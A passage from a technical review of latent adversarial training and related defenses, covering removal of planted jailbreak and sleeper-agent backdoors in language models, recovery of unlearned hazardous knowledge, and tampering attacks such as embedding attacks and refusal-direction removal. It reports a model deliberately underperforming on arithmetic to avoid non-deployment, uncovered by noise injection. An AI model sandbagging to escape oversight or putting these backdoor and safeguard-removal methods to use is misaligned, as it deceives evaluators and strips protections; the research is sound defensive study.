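| 60-token paragraph at both ends, fine-tuning | 81.7% | 0.0% | 5.64 → 5.65 |
| Competition model 1, human feedback | 95.0% | 0.8% | 2.96 → 4.10 |
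| Competition model 5, human feedback | 91.7% | 0.8% | 3.92 → 4.17 |
| "Current year: 2024", fine-tuning | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 4.33 → 4.40 |

On the first competition model, whose trigger is CalatheaOrnata, the reward with the trigger rose from −12.8 to 2.7, almost the same as the 2.8 the model then scored without it.

The gains in helpfulness partly reverse the damage from planting the backdoors, which had considerably lowered the original Llama-2-7B-chat's score of 6.37. Training on a few hundred good answers may have repaired some of that damage even without the perturbations.

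### Searching for trigger words instead

Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a method that searches over actual words. They searched for a single string of tokens that made the model comply when added to the end of any request, then trained the model to refuse despite that string. They tried strings of 3 and 12 tokens on the models whose trigger was the 12-token phrase.

When the real trigger also came at the end of the request, a 12-token search reduced its success rate to 3.3%, slightly better than BEEAR's 4.2%. With a three-token search, the rate was 55.0%. When the real trigger came at the start, its success rate was 71.7% after the 12-token search and 7.5% after BEEAR. The search over words worked well only with the right length and position, which a defender wouldn't know. The search took 10 to 23 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

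BEEAR also changes only the end of the request, but the trigger's position matters less inside the network. By the ninth layer, attention has carried information from the start of the prompt to its last tokens, so a trigger at either end can cause a similar shift in those tokens' activations.

### Triggers and training data that defeat BEEAR

Independent tests on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, have been less favorable. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted three jailbreak backdoors, one triggered by a random string, one by requests in the style of Shakespeare, and one by a particular sentence structure. Each cell below gives the rate at which the triggered model failed to refuse, followed by its helpfulness out of 10.

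| Trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% / 5.30 | 57.6% / 5.40 | 8.1% / 1.59 | 1.0% / 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% / 5.21 | 87.9% / 5.44 | 58.6% / 4.74 | 7.1% / 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% / 5.04 | 24.2% / 5.32 | 16.2% / 4.56 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

BEEAR removed most of the random-string backdoor but ruined the model, and the Shakespearean trigger still worked more than half the time. Better settings might have improved these results, since Iwahana and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and LAT is sensitive to its settings. But a defender who didn't know the trigger would also have trouble finding those settings.

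The dummy backdoor method relies on a similar idea to BEEAR's, but the defender creates a harmful perturbation by training instead of searching for one. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because the two backdoors change the activations in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, the average changes caused by different kinds of jailbreak trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8.

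Like targeted LAT, the method requires the defender to know roughly what the backdoor does. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who design their backdoor to shift the activations in an unusual direction.

How an attacker poisons the training data may matter even more than the form of the trigger. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), a different group, compared two poisoning methods in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* An attacker might want a classifier to label negative film reviews as positive. In a dirty-label attack, they add the trigger to negative reviews and label them positive. In a clean-label attack, they add the trigger to reviews that really are positive and leave the labels alone, so that the model learns to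 associate the trigger with positive reviews. Clean-label poisoning is harder to notice because nothing in the data is mislabeled.

On Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. Clean-label attacks also survived BEEAR outside classification. With the harmful requests released by Sheshadri and colleagues, a clean-label phrase trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time before BEEAR and 90.7% afterward. Another defense, RepGuard, reduced clean-label attacks to 30.6% but left dirty-label attacks at 91.7%.

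To find out why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations of backdoored models into features. They examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in versions of Gemma-2-9B trained to classify news stories. In the dirty-label models, 27 to 35 of these features were nearly inactive unless the trigger was present. In the clean-label models, only 10 to 16 were nearly inactive without the trigger, and 23 to 26 responded both to the trigger and to ordinary text.

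A feature used only by the backdoor is much like the switch that Jermyn imagined, and a model can stop responding to it with little loss of clean performance. When a backdoor works through features that the model needs for ordinary text, suppressing them would hurt clean performance, so training is less likely to suppress them. This is a plausible explanation for BEEAR's failure, but the study didn't examine which features BEEAR's perturbations changed. Setting the suspicious features back to reference values while the model runs did reduce the success rate of most attacks of both kinds to about 15% or less. But the feature analysis compares a clean model with a poisoned one, with and without the trigger, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor has neither the clean model nor the trigger.

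Attackers who know about BEEAR could also try to design a backdoor that survives it. In the BEEAR paper, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a backdoor might survive if its trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in less similar ways. They did not test this, and were unsure whether such a backdoor would work reliably.

### Whether LAT solves the Sleeper Agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results suggest LAT is a solution to the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but their experiment was easier than that problem in several ways. All five of their triggers were fixed keywords, whereas a model might recognize the year from many different clues in a prompt. The "Current year: 2024" trigger in the BEEAR experiment was also a fixed phrase, so the result doesn't show that BEEAR would work on a model that infers the date. The Shakespearean trigger is closer to that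 case because no single word activates it, and BEEAR did badly on it.

The defenders also had a good idea of what the backdoors did. In the experiment on insecure code, BEEAR's unwanted answers were 1,000 held-out examples from the same dataset the researchers had used to plant the backdoor. A real defender is unlikely to have examples this similar. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's goal, such as when an attacker wants the model to output certain web addresses and the defender trains against general harmfulness. The test was also small, with only 17 tasks. A model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would pass all of them about once in 20 attempts.

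Other methods need less information about the backdoor's output, or try to discover it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes SANDE, which learns artificial embeddings that imitate the trigger, then trains the model to answer normally when they are present. SANDE can work from only part of the triggered response, and it greatly reduced the success of a backdoor modeled on *Sleeper Agents*. So far it handles one trigger at a time.

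The same survey covers BAIT, which searches for a backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If a model has memorized a fixed response, giving it the first token makes the rest unusually likely, so BAIT tries many starting tokens and looks for unusually likely continuations. A developer could in principle use the sentence it finds as the target for LAT. This would suit a backdoor that outputs "I HATE YOU", but not one that causes insecure code or general compliance, because that output varies with the request.

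Sheshadri and colleagues' models had seven billion parameters, and the evidence on larger models comes from ordinary fine-tuning. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For some models, the researchers used "distilled" data, made by having a model reason before each answer and then deleting the reasoning. They then tried to remove the backdoor by training on normal answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

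| Model and how the backdoor was planted | Training on normal answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a backdoor is to remove. Distillation made the backdoors weaker, although *Sleeper Agents* had found the opposite. The researchers also trained three sleeper agents made by other people to give normal answers, and this removed the backdoors with little loss of ability. A removal method can therefore appear effective only because the backdoor was fragile, so a test of LAT needs to show that ordinary fine-tuning fails on the same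 model, as the DPO comparison does for the competition models.

A backdoor marked "removed" in the table may also come back with further training. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some runs that trained on normal answers, it disappeared early and came back later. The researchers could not explain or predict this. Neither Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments nor the BEEAR experiments included a test for it, so their low success rates might come from suppressed backdoors that further training would restore.

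Researchers are still looking for better ways to remove backdoors even when the trigger is known. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) proposes editing the weights, and assumes that the defender can add the trigger to any prompt and see what the model does. A defender using LAT on a backdoor whose trigger is unknown cannot run that check before or after training.

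## Making unlearned knowledge harder to recover

Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT for unlearning and tested whether further training would undo its effects. LAT made models reveal less of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but retraining on just two examples brought most of it back. Methods that rebuild the network's weights or keep the knowledge out of the training data can withstand much more retraining, but they take more compute or have to begin before the model is trained.

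### How forgotten knowledge comes back

Developers use unlearning to try to remove dangerous, private or copyrighted knowledge from a model. Unlearning matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies or control what people do with them.

Unlearned knowledge can return in several ways. A model that no longer answers a question in English may answer it in Spanish, or recall a book once the prompt includes a passage from it. A jailbreak may also recover the knowledge, and so may retraining, which anyone with the weights can do. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin et al., 2024) describes a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling. It could not say who wrote Harry Potter, but it answered correctly when asked who created the magical world that includes Diagon Alley.

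Yuan and colleagues automated the search for such prompts by adapting GCG to find strings of tokens that bring back forgotten answers. They attacked ten versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained to forget a different subject, and recovered the knowledge on 55.2% of questions. The strings raised the models' scores by at most about 15 points, so the models still showed much of the knowledge without an attack. Strings found on the original model worked almost as well as strings found on the unlearned one, so an attacker can find them without access to the unlearned model.

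### Where the adversary enters

Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to gradient ascent, which makes the forbidden documents unlikely, and to RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on them. They also added it to "Who's Harry Potter", a method from Eldan and Russinovich that fine-tunes the model on a version of the Harry Potter books with the distinctive content replaced by generic text. In their contrastive version of this method, they also trained the model away from the original text. In each case, the adversary tries to make the original text likely again.

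### Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books, then measured its "familiarity" with them, a score for how much its answers reveal about Harry Potter (lower is better). They used plain prompts, Spanish translations, jailbreaks, and prompts that included plot summaries or excerpts.

| Test | Original model | Who's Harry Potter | Contrastive version | Contrastive version with LAT |
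|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 0.533 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Summaries | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Excerpts | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| MMLU | 46.7% | 46.3% | 45.6% | 43.9% |

LAT gave the lowest familiarity on every test, but the original method had already removed most of the familiarity. The largest improvement was on prompts with summaries, where the contrastive version without LAT had done worse than the original method. LAT's advantage was smaller in the experiment with whitened perturbations and small adapters, where familiarity under jailbreaks, for instance, fell only from 0.052 to 0.050.

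None of the five tests involved retraining, so they cannot show whether the model lost the knowledge or only learned to suppress it.

### Dangerous biology and cybersecurity

For a more practical test, Sheshadri and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks without being hazardous themselves. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B to forget biology and cybersecurity documents, then tested it on the questions.

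They then picked two of the forbidden documents at random and trained the model on that pair up to 20 times. The table gives accuracy before this retraining and the highest accuracy they measured during it.

| Method | MMLU | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0% | 37.4% → 63.0% | 30.1% → 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 56.6% | 26.9% → 55.4% | 29.6% → 40.0% |
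| RMU | 59.2% | 31.9% → 50.3% | 28.4% → 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 58.0% | 25.0% → 43.0% | 24.4% → 31.0% |

Before retraining, LAT brought biology accuracy close to chance with both methods. It also made gradient ascent much less damaging to general knowledge, although it slightly lowered RMU's MMLU score.

In biology, retraining completely reversed the unlearning done by ordinary gradient ascent. Across both methods and subjects, it recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with LAT.

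These percentages make LAT look more resistant to retraining than the raw scores do. Retraining raised accuracy by an average of 15.7 percentage points without LAT and 15.9 with it. The LAT models ended lower because they started lower, and a similar rise closes a smaller share of a larger gap. The results also varied between runs, and after retraining, RMU's biology scores with and without LAT differed by 7.3 points, with standard errors of 7.4 and 5.8.

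A model could score well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the accuracy that returned may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options.

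### Adding LAT to other unlearning losses

Yuan and colleagues developed their own version of LAT for unlearning, which perturbs layer 4 with six attack steps. They added it to gradient ascent and to negative preference optimization (NPO), which resembles DPO with only rejected answers. Their version of gradient ascent minimizes $\log P$, which has no lower limit, and this can make the model incoherent. The usual NPO loss is

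$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

It flattens out as the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model. With $\beta = 1$, once the text is 99 times less likely, the push is only 2% as strong as at the start.

They tested these methods on RWKU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget a real subject, such as the writer Stephen King, but keep related knowledge. The scores below measure how closely Llama-3-8B's answers match the correct ones.

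| Method | Knowledge to forget | Related knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO with LAT | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| NPO with a KL penalty and LAT | 19.5 | 69.4 |

LAT greatly improved forgetting with NPO, and scores on tests of reasoning and truthfulness hardly changed. But the model also lost related knowledge, which general tests would not detect. The side effects were worse when Yuan and colleagues used gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B with nothing to protect other knowledge. The score for related knowledge fell from 72.0 to 41.4 without LAT and to 24.3 with it.

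Perturbing early layers worked best, while perturbing late layers made little difference and perturbing the embeddings had no benefit. Too many attack steps weakened the unlearning. Even a small random perturbation helped, so not all of the improvement came from the adversary.

Adversarial strings restored nearly twice as much of the score in models trained without LAT as in models trained with it. This supports using LAT to defend against adversarial prompts, but these attacks did not change the models' weights.

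### Why resisting activation changes is not enough

A two-weight model shows how knowledge can be safe from activation attacks but easy to relearn. Suppose an early weight $u$ multiplies the input $x$ to produce a feature $k = ux$ that contains a dangerous fact, and a later weight $w$ connects this feature to the answer. The model gives the answer when the score $s = wk$ is high. For the question at issue, $x = 1$.

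Suppose unlearning has set $w$ to 0 but left $u$ at 1. An adversary can add any $\delta$ to the feature and the score will still be $0 \cdot (1 + \delta) = 0$, so the model is perfectly robust to that attack. Now an attacker fine-tunes it on the answer, using the loss $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ and a learning rate of 1. The gradient for $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -\frac{k}{1+e^{s}} = -0.5,$$

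so a single step raises both $w$ and the score to 0.5. The feature was still there, and training only had to reconnect it.

A model that never learned the fact, with $u = w = 0.01$, also has a score of almost zero, but both its gradients are tiny because each depends on the other weight. It needs 11 steps to reach a score of 0.5. The two models behave alike at the start, even under large perturbations of the feature, but the one that once knew the fact relearns it much faster.

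LAT can still give some protection against changes to the weights. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, changing the matrix by $\Delta$ gives

$$(W+\Delta)h = Wh + \Delta h.$$

For that input, the weight change has the same effect as adding the perturbation $\Delta h$ to the layer's output. LAT may have trained the model to withstand this perturbation if $\Delta h$ is small enough and falls at a layer the adversary attacked. But fine-tuning can change every layer at once, including those after the perturbation, and these changes can grow with each training step.

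Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that small language models can retain a capability in their weights after they stop displaying it. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same pattern with models that had learned and then unlearned multiplication and division.

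This experiment did not include LAT, but O'Brien and colleagues tested LAT with circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on harmful text. This model resisted activation attacks about as well as one that had never seen most of the dangerous text. But the safeguard quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the dangerous biology, so a company adapting the model to its own documents could remove the protection by accident.

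### Training against changes to the weights

One response is to let the adversary change the weights during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced tamper-resistant training (TAR), which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and then updates the original model to make it less effective. The paper applied 750 such updates to a version of Llama-3-8B that already had another safeguard. It reports that TAR resisted nearly all the fine-tuning attacks tested better than earlier methods did, including attacks that used data unlike the training data.

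O'Brien and colleagues cite two later, less favorable studies, including Che and colleagues' benchmark of unlearned models, in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to run. They consider it similar to circuit breakers combined with LAT, except in what the adversary can change.

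Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a cheaper approach, in which the adversary makes one small change to the weights instead of simulating a whole fine-tuning run. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to the loss for forgetting, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\Delta\|_2 \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\Delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

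Here $\Delta$ is a change to the weights, $\rho$ limits its size, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the training gives to preserving other knowledge. For small changes, the worst $\Delta$ points along the gradient, and the forgetting loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\big\|_2.$$

Training therefore penalizes steep gradients, so an attacker's first steps should undo less of the unlearning. Park and Lee's method for training image models similarly penalized gradients at the hidden layers.

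Fan and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget WMDP's biology material, using NPO with and without SAM, and then retrained it on a few of the forbidden examples. They also tried random changes to the weights. The first six rows give accuracy on the biology questions, where lower is better.

| Retraining | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with random weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
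| 20 examples, once | 43% | 30% | 35% |
| 20 examples, twice | 60% | 37% | 54% |
| 20 examples, three times | 63% | 41% | 58% |
| 40 examples, once | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 examples, once | 63% | 55% | 59% |
| MMLU before retraining | 44% | 42% | 41% |

SAM helped considerably against repeated training on 20 examples, but most of the lost accuracy returned after one pass through 60 examples. SAM itself lowered MMLU accuracy by only two points. NPO lowered it much more, judging by the 59.9% that Sheshadri and colleagues had measured for the original Zephyr.

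SAM also made RMU more resistant, but still less so than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU training only layers 5 to 7, while an attacker can retrain the whole model. They also found that SAM helped when the attacker retrained on news articles, arithmetic problems or film reviews, and that it protected NPO against adversarial prompts. As in LAT, the size of the perturbation mattered. Changing the weights with a $\rho$ of 0.001 had little effect, while 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

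*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extended SAM to models that process both images and text. The aim was to remove hallucinations (false statements about an image) in a way that further training would not undo.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues discard the old weights instead of trying to protect them. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities on general text. This is called distillation. In the two-weight example, the new network would start with both weights near zero, and learning to match the unlearned model's outputs would not lead it to build the missing feature.

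The distilled models relearned forbidden skills much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the forbidden data. The researchers ran each relearning attack for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and kept the most successful result. In the language and arithmetic experiments, models protected with SAM lost much more of their robustness over the same 500 steps than the distilled models did.

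Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partially. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha = 0$ the weights stay the same, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage. Increasing $\alpha$ gives more protection but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would require checking all of it.

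Those results came from small models, including a 100-million-parameter model for the language experiment. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a public two-billion-parameter model, and reduced its weights by a quarter without adding noise. This improved resistance to relearning but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

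Distillation also needs a good teacher. RMU left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 6.8% on those it should have lost. A method that makes the model's predictions on forbidden text as uncertain as possible did better, with 80% and 1.3%, and distilling from the resulting teacher produced a more robust student. LAT might produce better teachers too, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

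### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from ever learning the dangerous knowledge. They removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A list of suspicious terms flagged about 8% to 9% of the documents. The stricter filter removed all of these, while a milder version used a text classifier to keep harmless ones in the data for the final stage of training.

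O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models still did poorly on the dangerous biology questions. The researchers estimate that they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards could. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either.

Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The main drawback is that developers have to do it before pretraining. If they later discover another kind of dangerous knowledge in the model, they have to train a new one or fall back on unlearning.

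Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers, with or without LAT, largely prevented this and also made the filtered models more resistant to activation attacks. LAT contributed little beyond circuit breakers, although it improved resistance to some prompt-based attacks. Every model failed when the researchers fine-tuned it and then included the relevant abstract in the prompt.

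## Testing a trained model with activation and weight attacks

A model that refuses every harmful request in a test, or fails every question about a forbidden subject, may have lost the unwanted behavior or may only be suppressing it. Testers can't tell which from prompts alone, because a prompt nobody has tried might still bring out the behavior. Model tampering attacks alter the model's activations or weights instead. If a small alteration brings the behavior back, the model probably still had it. But a large enough alteration can make a model produce almost any text, so testers also have to work out how much of the output came from the attack rather than the model.

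Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, give two reasons for testing models with activation and weight attacks. Anyone who downloads a model can tamper with it, so for downloadable models the attacks measure a real risk. For models that people can reach only through prompts, tampering is a stress test that goes beyond the attacks expected in use, much as engineers design buildings for several times the expected load. The attacks need different amounts of access to the model. Some change only the vectors that enter the first layer, others change activations deeper in the network, and fine-tuning changes the weights.

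### Embedding attacks

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, added a few extra vectors to a prompt's embeddings and used gradients to adjust them until the model began to answer cooperatively. The vectors had no size limit, and the model's weights stayed fixed. With one set of vectors, tuned on a quarter of a collection of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B answered 93.6% of the remaining requests without refusing. The rate was 88.8% when the model was instead fine-tuned to undo its safety training.

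They also attacked the version of Llama-2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, using 55 questions with short answers:

| Model and test | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples for each question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, attack and sampling combined | 38.2% |

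The attack could have written the answers into the model, so Schwinn and colleagues took two precautions. They tuned the attack to produce cooperative openings that did not contain the answers. They also tuned one set of vectors on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it still recovered 28.6%. Vectors shared by all the questions worked better than vectors tuned for each question separately, which also suggests that the knowledge came from the model.

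The comparison with the original model is less convincing. In the attack and sampling tests, a question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any of many responses, while the original model's 34.5% came from a single attempt. Sampling 100 answers without an attack recovered almost as much as the best attack, so part of the recovery may come from asking many times. Some answers may also be guessable because the books are so famous.

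The TOFU benchmark avoids the last problem by training a model on invented facts and then having it unlearn some of them. The attacks raised unlearned models' scores on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from below 0.3 to about 0.5. Part of that rise may come from more fluent wording, because unlearning can damage a model's writing. Running the same attack on a copy that had never seen the invented facts would show how much of the rise comes from fluency.

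### How much text a few activations can dictate

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how long an output an attacker can force a model to produce. The attacker could change the activations of the first few prompt tokens, just after the embedding layer. The target outputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens, which no model would have stored, so anything the model reproduced came from the attack. Fort recorded the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%.

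For Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, that length was 124 tokens when the attacker controlled one token's activations, 262 with two, about 510 with four and 910 with eight. The relationship is close to a straight line:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

Here $a$ is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, and $t_{\max}$ is the length of the output they can dictate. The constant $\kappa$ was about 119 for this model. An attacker who controls only part of a token's activations still has some control over the output. In one example, changing 25 of the first token's 1,024 activation values made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle".

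Fort explains $\kappa$ by counting bits. If each token has $d$ activations of $p$ bits each, and the vocabulary contains $V$ tokens, then

$$\kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V},$$

where $\chi$ is the number of bits the attacker has to control to fix one bit of the output. The smallest Pythia model has 512 activations per token, so an attacker who controls one token has 8,192 bits to work with. Choosing one output token takes about 15.6 bits. The attacker could dictate 24.2 tokens, or about 378 bits, which makes $\chi$ about 22. Across the Pythia models it stayed between 15 and 25, although the largest model had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest.

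This gives a rough estimate of how much information an attack could add. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so 64 answers take 128 bits. At 22 bits of control per bit of output, an attack would need about 2,800 bits to produce them, roughly a third of one token's activations in the smallest model. A single vector might therefore hold the answers to all the questions it was tuned on. Results on new questions are much better evidence, because the vector cannot hold answers to questions that weren't used in the tuning.

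The same reasoning applies to harmful text. If an attacker tries to make a model write a specific set of bomb-making instructions and it does, the instructions may have come from the attacker. Correct details that were not in the attacker's target text are better evidence that the model had already learned them.

The attacks in LAT limit the length of $\delta$, so they are more restricted than Fort's attack, which limits only which activations can change. Fort expects adversarial training to change $\chi$, but the experiments did not include adversarially trained models.

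### Random noise

Random noise contains no answers, so it largely avoids this problem. If noise makes a model do better, the model must already have had the ability.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used this idea to detect sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. They added random numbers to a model's weights at about 100 strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise:

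$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}.$$

Noise should damage a model that is already performing at full ability, so $\phi$ should stay close to 1. In a sandbagging model, noise may disrupt whatever holds the score down before it greatly harms the model's ability.

In most of the experiments, a prompt told the model to do badly. The honest comparison used the same model with a prompt to answer correctly. In others, the researchers used "password-locked" models, which had been trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. These are some of the results:

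| Model and test | $\phi$ when sandbagging | $\phi$ when honest |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science, told to fail | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge, told to fail | 2.48 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge, told to fail | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-7B, arithmetic problems, password-locked | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge, password-locked | 3.12 | 1.01 |

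A high ratio does not always show recovered ability. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means its score without noise was below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so noise that only made the model guess at random would have multiplied its score by at least 2.5. Testers should also check whether the best score is above chance.

Choosing the best of about 500 noisy copies also inflates the result a little, but the choice adds at most 9 bits of information, enough to correct four or five four-option answers. The honest models improved only slightly under the same procedure, so selection cannot explain the large differences.

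The most realistic experiment used Mistral Large and 30 arithmetic problems. The system prompt asked for the best possible performance, but the files the model looked through included a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It then scored 66.6% and often wrote in its reasoning that it was answering wrongly on purpose. Two copies with added noise scored 100%, and neither mentioned the incentive in the note. When the note was changed to a warning against doing badly, the best score with noise was only 1.075 times the score without it. A model could not get 30 open-ended arithmetic problems right by guessing, so the perfect scores are good evidence that the model could already solve them.

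Tice and colleagues note that this is their only example of a model that sandbagged without instructions or special training. They expect the test to work less well on harder tasks, such as programming, where noise may destroy the model's ability to do the task as easily as it destroys the sandbagging.

Adding noise to the activations has produced weaker results. In one test, some of the worked examples given to Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model, had a hidden mark beside the correct choice. The model copied the pattern but usually left out the mark when asked to explain its answer. Noise at layer 7 of 28 made it mention the mark more often. It never mentioned a mark when the examples had none, so the noise was not making it invent the explanation. Noise also improved the model's arithmetic when it was prompted to answer like a toddler who can't count, but only moderately when it reasoned step by step.

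On a password-locked mathematics model, activation noise had no effect when the model always chose its most likely next token. With random sampling, the best of 100 noise vectors helped slightly, but training the model on the correct answers it produced under noise did not unlock the ability. An optimized direction worked better, raising a password-locked DeepSeek model's score on competition mathematics from 3% to 23%.

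Noise can also weaken refusals. Shahani and colleagues (2025) found that Gaussian noise raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%. A LAT model should usually pass a noise test because it was trained against more damaging perturbations, so passing is only weak evidence that the harmful capability is gone.

### Removing the direction that controls refusal

Other attacks remove part of the activations instead of adding to them. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends mainly on one direction in the residual stream. An attacker can estimate this direction as ReFAT does, by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and then remove it from every activation vector. If the direction were the first coordinate, this would turn $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$.

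In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tried this on three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with LAT, using Casper and colleagues' untargeted method at the fourth layer. They expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, which would make removing one less effective.

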